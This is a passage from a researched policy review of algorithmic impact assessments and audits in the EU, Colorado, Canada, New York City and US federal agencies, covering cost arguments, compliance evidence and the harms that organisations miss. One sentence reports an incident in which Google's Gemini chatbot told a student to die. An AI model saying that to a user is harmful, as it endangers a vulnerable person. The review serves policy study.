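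Courts offer another source of power. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2023) argue in *Taking Algorithms to Courts* that assessments could give the public procedural rights, provided the law lets people bring cases and challenge the documents. The groups that defeated SyRI did so by suing the Dutch state, which they could do without a seat on the system's design team.

### What older assessments have changed

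Environmental and privacy assessments have existed long enough to test the argument that assessments become paperwork. But Selbst, Metcalf and colleagues, and CECU offer mostly legal history and expert opinion, and their evidence does not show how often an assessment changed a decision.

Environmental law gives some support to each side. The American law of 1970 set ambitious goals but did not specify outcomes. In 1980 the Supreme Court overturned a lower court's ruling that environmental concerns should carry decisive weight. Selbst concludes that American lawyers now regard impact assessment as purely procedural. Metcalf and colleagues point out, however, that the agency judging an environmental assessment is separate from the developer and can demand changes. The assessors may also include biologists, chemists and archaeologists, a much wider range of expertise than most software reviews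 have.

The best argument that these assessments work is indirect. Selbst cites Bradley Karkkainen's point that a full environmental impact statement is expensive, and that a developer can avoid one by adopting practices regulators have already accepted. This gives developers a reason to plan cleaner projects from the start. A researcher who looked only at full statements would miss this effect, because the improved projects never need one.

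Canada's impact levels create a similar incentive, since a department avoids peer review if its score stays within Level I. It can keep the score there by designing a safer system or by giving more favourable answers. Researchers could check whether published scores cluster just below each threshold, then compare the answers with the systems to find out why. The employment insurance model, three points short of Level II, would be a good place to start.

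The record on privacy looks weaker. American agencies assess their own effects on privacy and then declare those assessments adequate, according to Metcalf and colleagues. In Europe, CECU found that data protection impact assessments are often minimal, unpublished and done without public participation. CECU relied on existing documents and interviews with ten experts, so its findings don't show how common such assessments are. Pilots of methods such as FRAIA went better, but they had expert facilitators, whom ordinary offices working from a template to a deadline usually lack.

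Supporters of assessment can reply that even a poor assessment leaves evidence. Outsiders can criticise the employment insurance model, for example, because the department had to publish its answers. But this reply does not apply when the assessment stays private, as a full assessment under Article 27 may.

The paperwork argument would be hard to defend if organisations often changed or abandoned systems because of something they first learned from an assessment. Interviews, such as those held by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, can reveal what assessors look for, but we can less easily learn from them what an organisation would have done without the duty to assess. Canada could provide better evidence by publishing the assessment from the design phase alongside the one from just before launch.

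### The cost of compliance

Sceptics concerned about the workload point out that much of it is the same for a large organisation as for a small one. Suppose an assessment takes 200 hours. That is a little over a minute per claim for an office with 10,000 claims a year, but 24 minutes per claim for an office with 500. The smaller office may decide that the software isn't worth the trouble, even if its claimants would have been better off with it.

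Delaying a system that works can also do harm. If a county waited three months for peer review before using a tool like the one in Grimon and Mills's child-protection trial, some children might suffer injuries that the tool could have prevented. But nobody would know that the tool helped if researchers had not tested it first. Many hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model without waiting for outside tests and used a poor product for years.

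The European Commission made a narrower argument, about uncertainty more than the duties themselves, when it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025. It said in the proposal that standards, guidance and national authorities were all late, that companies would face much higher costs if they had to comply without them, and that small companies bear a disproportionate share of the burden. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) likewise reports that companies and others had often asked for clearer guidance more than for changes to the rules.

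The European Commission estimated that its AI amendments could save between €297.2 million and €433.2 million. In *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), it promised savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 from the whole package of digital reforms, which also covers data and cybersecurity. The AI estimate covers only savings from the amendments, so it does not show what the AI Act costs a typical company or whether the Act's benefits exceed its costs.

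The Commission did not carry out a formal impact assessment of its proposal. It said the changes were technical and left no policy options worth comparing, although keeping the original dates was an obvious one. It also expected no change in the law's effect on fundamental rights, because the same systems would have to meet the same requirements. That overlooks the people subject to those systems during the delay.

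### What the European Union adopted in June 2026

The European Parliament approved the amendments on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, followed on 29 June. The Commission had wanted to tie the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026) gives the dates in the adopted law. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that scores job applicants, apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months.

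Some changes will outlast the postponement. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) explains that the simpler compliance rules for small companies now extend to firms with up to 750 employees, within certain financial limits. The Commission can also exempt products from parts of the Act if other EU laws protect people at least as well. The law firm still advises companies to treat the amendments mainly as extra time to prepare, since most obligations remain.

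Critics who objected to the cost therefore won a delay and some relief for smaller firms, but not the removal of the high-risk rules. If the standards are ready by December 2027, the Commission's main reason for the delay will no longer apply. Critics who still want to postpone the rules would then have to show that the duties themselves cost too much.

### Colorado dropped its assessments before they began

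In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a law on the use of AI in important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and healthcare. The law required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and it made impact assessments mandatory every year. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite his reservations. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many people in the technology industry feared companies would avoid doing business in the state.

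In 2025 the legislature postponed the law but could not agree on changes to its substance. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked the law's enforcement on 27 April 2026. Legislators introduced a replacement four days later. It passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that the replacement drops both the duty of care and the annual impact assessments. The original law was due to take effect on 30 June, so no company had to carry out an assessment under it.

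The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises the new duties, which start on 1 January 2027. A deployer must tell people when it uses technology that materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe the technology's role in plain language. That person can have factual errors in their data corrected and ask for a human to reconsider the decision. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, companies must first get 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed.

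*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, objects that the new version removes important safety and testing requirements. The change also shifts work from companies to the people they reject. Someone who learns why a landlord's software rejected them can correct a wrong address or a false criminal record that an annual assessment might miss. But finding out whether the software rejects Black applicants more often than white ones requires comparing results for many applicants, and the new law gives individuals no means of doing so.

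Business groups still consider the new duties too heavy. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw also complained that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of what the rules would cost companies. The Colorado Joint Budget Committee's *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* (2026) did estimate the state's own costs, at $46,190 and 0.4 of a full-time post for the first financial year.

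In late November, the law was still due to start on time, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine had warned earlier, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

### Weighing costs against harm

Supporters of the duties reply that harm is expensive too, and that it seldom falls on the people who chose the system. A few hundred hours of assessment would be worth the expense if they prevented one scandal like MIDAS in Michigan or the false fraud accusations against Dutch parents. But this assumes that the assessment would have found the problem and that someone would have acted on it, which critics of paperwork doubt. Money spent on a duty that changes nothing is wasted, so supporters need evidence that assessments prevent harm to answer both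 the sceptics who object to the expense and those who doubt that the paperwork works.

They can also lighten the duties without abolishing them. A regulator could supply a worked example for common systems, or let small towns that use the same software share an assessment, as long as each town checks the results on its own cases. Canada already requires less of systems with low impact scores.

Lawmakers in Colorado and the European Union acted on predictions of cost, because the duties they dropped or postponed had not yet applied to companies. Researchers have to measure the effects where similar duties are in force, such as in Canada's federal government or New York City, which requires bias audits of hiring tools. They could record the hours and fees for each system, the length of any delay, and how many projects organisations abandoned and why. The cost argument would be much weaker if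 the expense were small compared with the price of the systems, and if small organisations adopted useful software as readily as similar ones without the duties.

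## Do organisations find the harms that matter when they assess themselves?

An impact assessment can only prevent a harm that somebody notices. The people filling in the form might overlook a harm, rate it as trivial, or choose a remedy that doesn't work. Researchers have looked for these failures by interviewing organisations about their own systems, comparing one finished assessment with what affected people wrote online, and trying out assessment forms on students.

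### Interviews in five countries

Between summer 2024 and early 2025, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which advises EU institutions and governments, held 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Twenty-six were with people who worked for organisations that develop or use AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement or public benefits. The other 12 were with experts, such as academics and people who had once worked on similar systems.

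FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that none of the organisations it studied assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks. Some also looked for bias. One organisation that used recruitment software measured bias by sex and age, which raised awareness but led to no new procedures. A provider said it had not developed internal guidelines because its customers had not shown enough interest in rights.

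In four of the five areas, no provider or deployer mentioned the right most closely connected with the purpose of the software.

| Area | What the software did | Right that no provider or deployer mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Assessed young children's reading | Right to education |
| Employment | Ranked or assessed job applicants, or recommended jobs | Freedom to choose an occupation and right to work |
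| Law enforcement | Looked for false complaints to the police, or assessed the risks prisoners pose | Presumption of innocence and right of defence |
| Public benefits | Classified health data for insurance claims, or transcribed conversations with applicants | Right to social security and social assistance |

Several interviewees spotted harms without knowing the legal terms for them. One deployer of reading software realised that it might underrate children who speak another language at home, because they would not know some of the words. The deployer asked the provider to change the texts. Others saw that eye-tracking software could misjudge children with dyslexia or poor sight.

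These people had thought more about how the software might be wrong than about how a wrong score would affect a child's schooling, a question the right to education would have led them to ask. An expert warned that teachers might rely on inaccurate information for a long time, or label a child a slow reader. Yet one deployer said that parents receive a letter calling the analyses "completely objective", and there was no formal way to complain about the results.

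A provider of software that identifies asylum applicants' dialects saw no risk to the right to asylum, but then said that the software's evidence might influence the decision. An expert said that if the software fails to recognise a dialect, officials will presume that the applicant is lying.

Awareness of risks to fundamental rights was lowest in law enforcement, where the only provider and one of the two deployers knew of no particular risk. The other deployer, whose system assesses prisoners, said that two audits had found no bias in the variables it used. But an expert told FRA that the same system appeared to give Roma prisoners systematically higher risk scores. FRA promised its interviewees anonymity, so outsiders cannot check either account. Both could be true if the system does not record ethnicity, because an audit limited to those variables could miss a bias against the Roma.

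### A person to catch the mistakes

When the interviewees did identify a risk, many relied on human oversight to deal with it. They described instructions, training and video demonstrations for the staff who would check the software's output. In most cases, FRA could not tell why an organisation had chosen a safeguard or whether anybody had tested it.

Human oversight is "not a blanket solution", because people may trust the output too much or fail to spot errors (FRA, 2025). In Allegheny County, staff still investigated 57% of the families whom the software fault had wrongly flagged. An organisation that writes "a caseworker reviews every result" on its form has therefore not shown how well that review works. It could find out by including known errors in a test and counting how many the caseworkers catch.

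The interviews have clear limits. They took place before the AI Act's assessment duties applied and before the EU had issued a template for those assessments. Non-binding templates such as the Dutch FRAIA already existed, but many interviewees were still waiting for guidance on the Act. FRA says the views are not representative, and it struggled to find people willing to talk. Organisations with worse practices may have been more likely to refuse. Interviewees also gave the answers that came to mind in conversation, and a project team with a week to think might have listed more.

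FRA had already found in 2020 that organisations thought mostly about technical matters and data protection. By 2025 they knew more about discrimination, but FRA concluded that this awareness did not necessarily improve their assessments or safeguards.

### How Canada assessed its visa software

The interviews don't show whether organisations do better when assessments are compulsory. Assessments are already compulsory in Canada, where the immigration department, IRCC, has published one for the software that handles visitor visa applications from abroad.

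The software sorts applications by complexity. Routine ones include those from some people whom Canada has approved to visit in the past ten years, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022). The software automatically approves routine applicants' eligibility, meaning that they meet the conditions for a visit. An officer then checks whether anything, such as a criminal record, makes them inadmissible, and makes the final decision. Officers assess everyone else's eligibility themselves. IRCC (2022) stressed that the system never refuses an application or recommends a refusal when it extended the software to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada on 24 January 2022.

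The department had published its assessment three days earlier, as it confirmed in a reply to a parliamentary question (IRCC, *Q-1772*, 2023). The system scored Level II, which means moderate impact. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined the department's answers. The department chose "little to no impact" for the system's effect on people's rights and freedoms. It reasoned that the software sorts applications, automates only favourable findings and follows the law.

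Those reasons cover what the software decides but not what happens to the people it does not approve. Faster handling of routine files might free officers to deal with the remaining applications sooner, or the remaining applicants might wait as long as before while others overtake them. The assessment gives little detail on how sorting affects processing, what information the software uses or how it defines complexity, partly because only nine of the form's 65 questions about risk ask for a long written answer.

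Sorting could also affect refusals indirectly. The department does not show officers the sorting rules or the software's analysis. But an officer who receives a file for an eligibility check could presumably work out that the software had not classified it as routine.

Bellissimo Law Group, an immigration law firm, also warned in a brief to Parliament that the system may carry over any bias in officers' past decisions, because it learns from them. Favouring people who have visited before could have a similar effect, because people from countries whose citizens Canada has often refused are less likely to have visited. The assessment describes tests for gender bias, but Das and colleagues found little in it about nationality or wealth.

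The National Research Council, a federal research organisation outside the department, reviewed the system and called the approach "excellent, simple and clear". The reviewers praised the transparency of the model, a decision tree that reaches its result through a series of simple questions. They also suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the decision tree because it is easier to explain.

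The reviewers mainly examined the modelling, though, and said much less about how officers decide. Their report dates from 2018, according to the open-data entry for the assessment, and does not cover everything in the directive that followed in 2019. They therefore cannot have checked the answers the department published in 2022 or confirmed the impact level, as reviewers are now supposed to do first.

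### What visa applicants wrote on Reddit

Das and colleagues compared the assessment with discussions on Reddit, a website of forums on particular subjects. In September 2025 they collected 3,227 posts from five forums about immigration to Canada. They used a program to group the posts by topic, then read those in the groups that dealt directly with visitor visas.

In many of these posts, people were trying to understand a refusal. One described a traveller who needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours and had declared 1,500 Canadian dollars for it. The refusal letter said that his assets were insufficient for the purpose of the trip, and the poster asked whether this was really too little. Others wondered whether owning property would help, or whether an American visa would speed up an application. Nobody could tell them, so they compared cases and guessed.

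The other main subject was waiting. One person reported that the official processing time had risen from around 210 days to over 390. People worried about weddings, job offers and university courses. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth in November, but Canada had already refused them once and she was afraid that a second refusal would hurt their chances later. The questionnaire describes the system's effects as moderate and reversible, but if her parents' visas came after the birth, they would still have missed it.

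Das and colleagues conclude that impact assessments neglect time as a form of harm. They also argue that the gains in speed go mainly to people whose cases were already simple.

This evidence supports little more than that. Only 3 of the 42 topics directly concerned visitor visas, and they made up about 5% of the posts, or roughly 160. People who received a visa quickly have little reason to write about it. Officers made every refusal, and the posts don't show whether the software made anyone's wait longer or shorter. Staff shortages or a surge in applications could produce the same complaints.

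Another program, Chinook, may also be involved. Officers have used it since 2018 to summarise visa applications so that they can process them faster. Lawyers complained that it led to refusals with generic reasons, similar to what the applicants on Reddit described. The assessment of the sorting software does not address that complaint because it covers only that program, while applicants experience the combined effect of several programs, the officers and the queue.

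The case shows that a department can complete and publish the questionnaire but leave out the effect that applicants discuss most, even though it has the records to measure it. IRCC could compare waiting times and refusal rates before and after January 2022, separately for each nationality and for routine and other applications. The case doesn't establish that the software harmed anyone.

The rules themselves exclude some harms from assessment. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* explains that a tool needs no assessment if it neither makes nor recommends a decision about a client. Software that only assigns study-permit applications to officers is exempt for this reason. Yet a tool that sorts files into different queues can affect how long people wait, even if it makes no decisions about them.

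### Risks to the company and risks to everyone else

Organisations may be better at noticing harms that could also hurt them. A study of American company reports, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), offers some support for this. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important. The study took 1,901 incidents in which an AI system had caused harm and checked whether the companies involved had disclosed that type of risk before or after the incident.

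Companies had done neither for half of the incidents. They had warned in advance of the relevant risk in 67% of cases where a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but in 2% of cases involving damage to the news and information people rely on, to democratic processes or to the distribution of power. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had disclosed the first type of risk but not the second.

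Companies write these disclosures for investors and may lawfully leave out harms to others that they know about, so the disclosures are only a rough guide to what companies would find in an impact assessment. The share of missed incidents also depends on how strictly the researchers matched incidents to warnings. It falls to 42% with seven broad categories of risk instead of 24 narrow ones, and to 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts as a match.

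Allmendinger and colleagues think that companies disclose the harms they can be held accountable for. The European interviews fit this explanation, since organisations there thought most about data protection, an area with established regulators and heavy fines. But those organisations had also been writing data protection assessments for years, using templates, which may also explain their focus. If they learned to look for privacy problems because they had to assess privacy, requiring them to assess other rights might lead them to look for problems with those too.

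### Three forms in a classroom

An early experiment suggests that a form can direct people's attention. In March 2023, Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, asked 38 students on a university course about AI and society to assess an imaginary product, a realistic video chatbot. Each team of three or four had students playing a machine-learning scientist, a product manager and a representative of the users. Half the teams assessed the chatbot as a general-purpose product, and the others as a tool for interviewing job applicants. Each team filled in a form from the Canadian government, the US government's CIO Council or Microsoft.

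The students answered the same questions before and after. They chose the most urgent of seven values, such as fairness or safety, and listed three issues the developers should address. They also rated, on scales up to 5, how excited and how concerned they were about generative AI, and how responsible machine-learning experts are for dealing with the problems.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
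| Average concern | 4.00 | 4.32 |
| Average excitement | 4.11 | 3.94 |
| Average responsibility of machine-learning experts | 4.24 | 4.50 |

Half the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent. Afterwards, some listed issues that nobody had raised before, such as job losses and the need for an audit trail, and more students suggested remedies.

The concerns students added depended on the questions in their form. Five students who used Microsoft's form listed stereotyping as a top concern, and no one with another form did. Several began to worry about children after using the American government's form, the only one with a question about them. A question about the right to education would therefore probably make people in schools think about it, but they may miss any harm that the form leaves out.

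The students also found weaknesses in the forms that matter outside a classroom. Closed questions hid nuance, and the answers to open questions depended on the respondent's imagination. One student pointed out that Canada's form asked whether a procedure existed but not what it had to contain. Another could not work out how that form converted answers into points. All three forms worked less well for the general-purpose chatbot, because the students could not tell who would use it or for what.

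Johnson and Heidari present their numbers as suggestive and ran no tests of statistical significance. Every team filled in a form, so there is no way to separate the effect of the form from the effect of discussing the product with other people. The students had no customers, budget or deadline. The product did not exist, so no one could check whether the students had found the right harms.

### Asking an AI for ideas

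Newer experiments test whether AI can help with these assessments. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reports on ten workshops with 54 participants, in which teams with and without AI assistance listed a system's possible effects and proposed remedies. Some teams brainstormed without a set method, while others used a structured one, such as tracing chains of consequences outwards from the system or imagining what one particular person would see, hear and feel.

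AI assistance improved the quality of assessments of a chatbot companion, judged by criteria such as how plausible and how unusual the ideas were. It made little difference to quality for software that allocates donated kidneys. Govers and colleagues suggest that AI is less useful where an assessment requires deep expertise. Most systems that help make decisions about people are closer to the kidney example, because their effects depend on the rules and habits of a particular office. Participants preferred to do the early thinking themselves and used the AI more for organising ideas and working out remedies.

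AI models also have trouble with the step that the European organisations found hard. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) tested leading models on structured tasks in human rights reasoning and found that they regularly did poorly at identifying which issues a situation raised. This was a small pilot, and models are improving fast, but for now an organisation that doesn't know which rights its software affects can't count on a chatbot to identify them reliably.

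Such experiments may also make the tools look better than they are. People who already care about responsible AI are more likely to volunteer, as *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) points out. A manager who sees the assessment as an obstacle may use the same form differently.

### Would better guidance and outside reviewers fix this?

Supporters of impact assessment can reasonably reply that the organisations in the European interviews did badly at a task that the AI Act did not yet require and for which the EU had not yet issued a template. Several interviewees asked for a checklist or template, and some wanted training. FRA, which is helping the AI Office write the template for Article 27, proposes that every assessment cover privacy, discrimination and people's ability to challenge a decision, and then the rights that matter most in the area concerned. One interviewee's firm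 already asks clients about 50 rights and saves time by first ruling out those that the system could not affect.

The classroom results suggest that this would work for harms that organisations forget. It would do less about harms that they consider and dismiss. Canada's questionnaire already asks about effects on rights, and the immigration department answered that there were almost none. More specific questions, such as how long applicants would wait if the software did not approve them and how long they waited before, would have been harder to dismiss because the department would have had to give figures that others could check.

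Some organisations also lack staff with the expertise to use a template well. FRA notes that this was true of some government bodies with which the developers of the Dutch method FRAIA tested it. Interviewees in law enforcement doubted that they needed to assess fundamental rights at all. Better guidance will not persuade them, but a legal duty might at least make them start doing assessments.

Outside reviewers could catch harms that an organisation overlooks or plays down, and FRA concludes that self-assessment works properly only alongside independent oversight. The interviews did not test that conclusion, because the researchers did not ask about oversight, though some interviewees raised it. The Canadian case suggests that reviewers need more than independence. The National Research Council had no obvious reason to favour the immigration department, but it reviewed the model, and the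 quality of a decision tree has little bearing on whether someone's parents arrive before the birth. Reviewers also need instructions to examine what happens to people, and access to the records that would show it.

They also need to hear from those people. FRA spoke to six members of the public in a country where the police use the software that looks for false complaints. Several worried about bias, and the group saw the secrecy around such systems as the main risk. One asked how anyone could complain about a system they didn't know existed. Six people are too few to represent the public, but talking to them took little effort and raised problems that the provider and a deployer in law enforcement had not seen.

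People can comment on a finished assessment only if they can understand it. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), a study with 235 participants, tested a short card that sets out the risks and benefits of a use of AI. The study reports that the card helped developers and compliance experts as well as ordinary people.

Researchers could test self-assessment more rigorously by having two teams assess the same system, one from the organisation and one from outside that includes people the system affects. Experts could then grade both assessments without knowing who wrote them. *Privy* (2025) used this kind of blind grading to compare privacy assessments that 24 practitioners had written using either an AI tool or a plain template. After the system had been in use for a year, researchers could check the harms each team predicted against the complaints, appeals and errors that had occurred. Sceptics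 of self-assessment would have to reconsider if the organisation's own team had predicted most of these problems. If the outside team had predicted many more, governments would have good reason to pay for outside assessments.

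## Are assessments and audits carried out, published and enforced?

Better templates and outside reviewers help only if organisations carry out the assessments that the law requires. Checking whether they do is hard, because a researcher has to know which organisations a duty covers and what each has produced. The EU's assessment duty offers no evidence yet, since lawmakers have postponed it to December 2027. However, New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023, and several governments publish registers of the algorithms they use.

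### New York's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) regulates "automated employment decision tools", such as software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. After two delays, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023.

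The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group, and for combinations of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. That is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8 and could prompt a federal discrimination inquiry. But the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies as long as it publishes the figure.

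In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for these documents as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the results and emailed the employers to ask about anything missing. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports the findings.

| Employers | Number checked | With a bias audit | With a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
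| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The law had also been in force for less than five months.

### Why a missing audit may be lawful

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use these tools, and others may use them in ways the law does not cover. The city's rules apply only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two companies could rank applicants with the same program, and only the one that gave the ranking more weight than any other criterion would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and outsiders cannot see how it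 uses the tool. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The students could also have missed some documents. Employers may send the notice by email or post after someone applies, but the students did not apply. They often clicked through 17 or more pages of a website without finding anything, and fewer than a third of the documents they thought might be bias audits were bias audits.

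In the remaining cases, the employer is breaking the law. It may not know about the law, may be using a tool while it waits for an auditor, or may have decided not to publish a finished audit. *Null Compliance* takes its title from the fact that the absence of a published audit proves neither compliance nor a violation. Researchers can count the employers that complied, but they cannot calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many employers the law covers.

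The audits that employers did post look suspiciously good. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet in interviews for a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many, if not most, tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. Some said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

An employer has a financial reason to withhold a low ratio. Posting a ratio of 0.7 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the fine for posting nothing. That fine is $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation, or at most $547,500 a year for a single violation, and the employer risks it only if somebody complains and the city can establish that the law covers the tool. Selective posting would explain the high ratios, but so would faulty measurement or a sample of employers whose tools happened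 to be fairer than most.

The audits also leave out some of the people most at risk of unfair treatment. The city lets auditors exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because results for so few people are unreliable. Employers omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for indigenous groups.

One company told the researchers that it complies with the law by not using automated tools for jobs in New York City, though it uses them elsewhere. For that company, the duty to audit worked as a use restriction, an effect that a survey of posted audits would miss.

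Auditors also have trouble getting access to the tools. Most employers lease their software, and usually neither the employer nor its auditor can examine the vendor's training data or the model's workings. The city can regulate employers within its borders but not vendors based elsewhere. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also leave auditors to work out how to get access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

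Some employers that used the same vendor posted the same report, so the 18 audits amounted to 13 different documents. A shared report can be misleading because one employer's applicants may differ from those of the others.

### One problem found where auditors saw seventeen

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a New York State Comptroller audit that called the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DCWP mostly waited for complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. Real complaints were probably rare anyway, because applicants who have received no notice have no reason to suspect that software was involved.

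DCWP reviewed the bias audits that 32 companies had posted and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Some of these might have an innocent explanation, but DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so much of the difference probably came from how carefully each office read the audits. Even a careful review of posted audits would not reveal employers that should have posted one but did not.

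DCWP accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and write down its procedures. It also agreed to interview companies and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. The demonstrations could matter most, because they would let inspectors judge for themselves whether the law covers a tool.

The city has since put more effort into enforcement generally. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes the first ten months of DCWP's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The agency now has more money and staff and a new research division, and algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. The city's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, as The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026)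 reports. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees. These steps make enforcement more likely, but their effect should be judged by fines, corrected audits and the results if students repeated their 2023 search.

### Counting Canada's assessments

Canada's federal government published its first register of AI systems in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, which come from 42 departments and agencies, and found that 86% of the systems are for internal use. The entries describe what each system can do and how it saves time, but contain little information about how staff are trained to use it, how much discretion they keep or how uncertain the results are.

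Departments publish their impact assessments separately. Dividing the number of published assessments by 409 would not give a compliance rate, because the two lists cover different things. The register covers AI of every kind, while the duty to assess covers only software that helps make decisions about people, whether or not it is AI. A program that summarises documents for civil servants belongs in the register but would normally need no assessment. A simple set of rules for awarding a payment may need an assessment without belonging in the register.

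The register and the published assessments also cover different periods. The register includes early projects, which need no published assessment until launch, and may include systems older than the duty.

Dividing by the 57 or so systems that are not for internal use would be just as misleading. Only officers use the software that sorts visa applications, but it affects every applicant. To calculate a real rate, someone would have to decide whether the directive applies to each system in the register. The government could make this easy by adding a field to the register that either links to the assessment or states why the system does not need one.

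### High-impact AI in American federal agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, compiles a public inventory of the AI uses that American federal agencies report. Under OMB's current guidance, a use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, among other things, people's rights, safety or access to critical services. Agencies must report on each high-impact system in operation, including its impact assessment, testing, monitoring, staff training and how people can appeal. The deadline for these risk-management duties was April 2026.

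US federal agencies now publish more about their use of AI. An early study found that roughly half of agencies or more had not produced an AI inventory. The federal inventory then grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025, according to *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026), which compared three years of entries to see how agencies' accounts of the same systems changed. Because the entries had no permanent identifiers, the researchers matched them by title and description, and linked 1,332 uses between 2024 and 2025.

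Agencies left the question about potential impacts blank for 102 (45%) of the high-impact systems in operation in 2025. All but eight of these systems belonged to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Only 18% of high-impact systems had an established training programme for their operators. Some agencies admitted in their answers that the work was unfinished. The Department of Homeland Security was already using a tool to screen job applicants' résumés when it reported that the tool's "potential impacts will be identified during AI Impact Assessment".

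An agency can also end its duty to report on a system's assessments, monitoring and appeals by moving the system out of the top category. Of the 272 linked uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 228 moved to the new top category, high-impact, in 2025. The other 44 did not, and agencies had to justify the change for only 16 of them. The remaining 28 moved directly to the ordinary category, which requires no explanation, and agencies gave none for 18 of them.

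The written justifications were often no more informative. The Department of Justice used the same sentence, taken from the definition of high-impact AI, for all 32 of its entries that needed a justification. Some reclassifications may have been correct, but a reader cannot tell which. PATTERN, a tool that estimates a prisoner's risk of reoffending, appears twice in the 2025 inventory. One part of the department classed it as high-impact and another did not.

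Information also disappeared when agencies rewrote their entries. In 2024, Veterans Affairs described the medical and social data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score and listed race, sex, age and socioeconomic status among the model's features. A year later it left the same questions blank. Homeland Security's Hurricane Score can lead to stricter or more lenient requirements for the people it rates. In 2024 the department named false positives and bias as risks and said people could contest an outcome. In 2025 it mentioned only false positives and said the law ruled out appeals. The department did not explain either change, and it retired the score in July 2026.

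Das and colleagues studied what agencies reported, not what they did, so a blank answer does not prove that nobody assessed the system. They worked from the files as they stood in April 2026. Veterans Affairs later completed its answers for most of its systems and moved the rest to categories that did not require answers. Someone who read only the consolidated inventory would not know about either change. Das and colleagues recommend permanent identifiers, a stated reason for every reclassification, and a public record of earlier answers. They expect similar problems in Canada when a second register replaces the first, which is due to happen by the end of 2026.

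### Registers in the Netherlands and Germany

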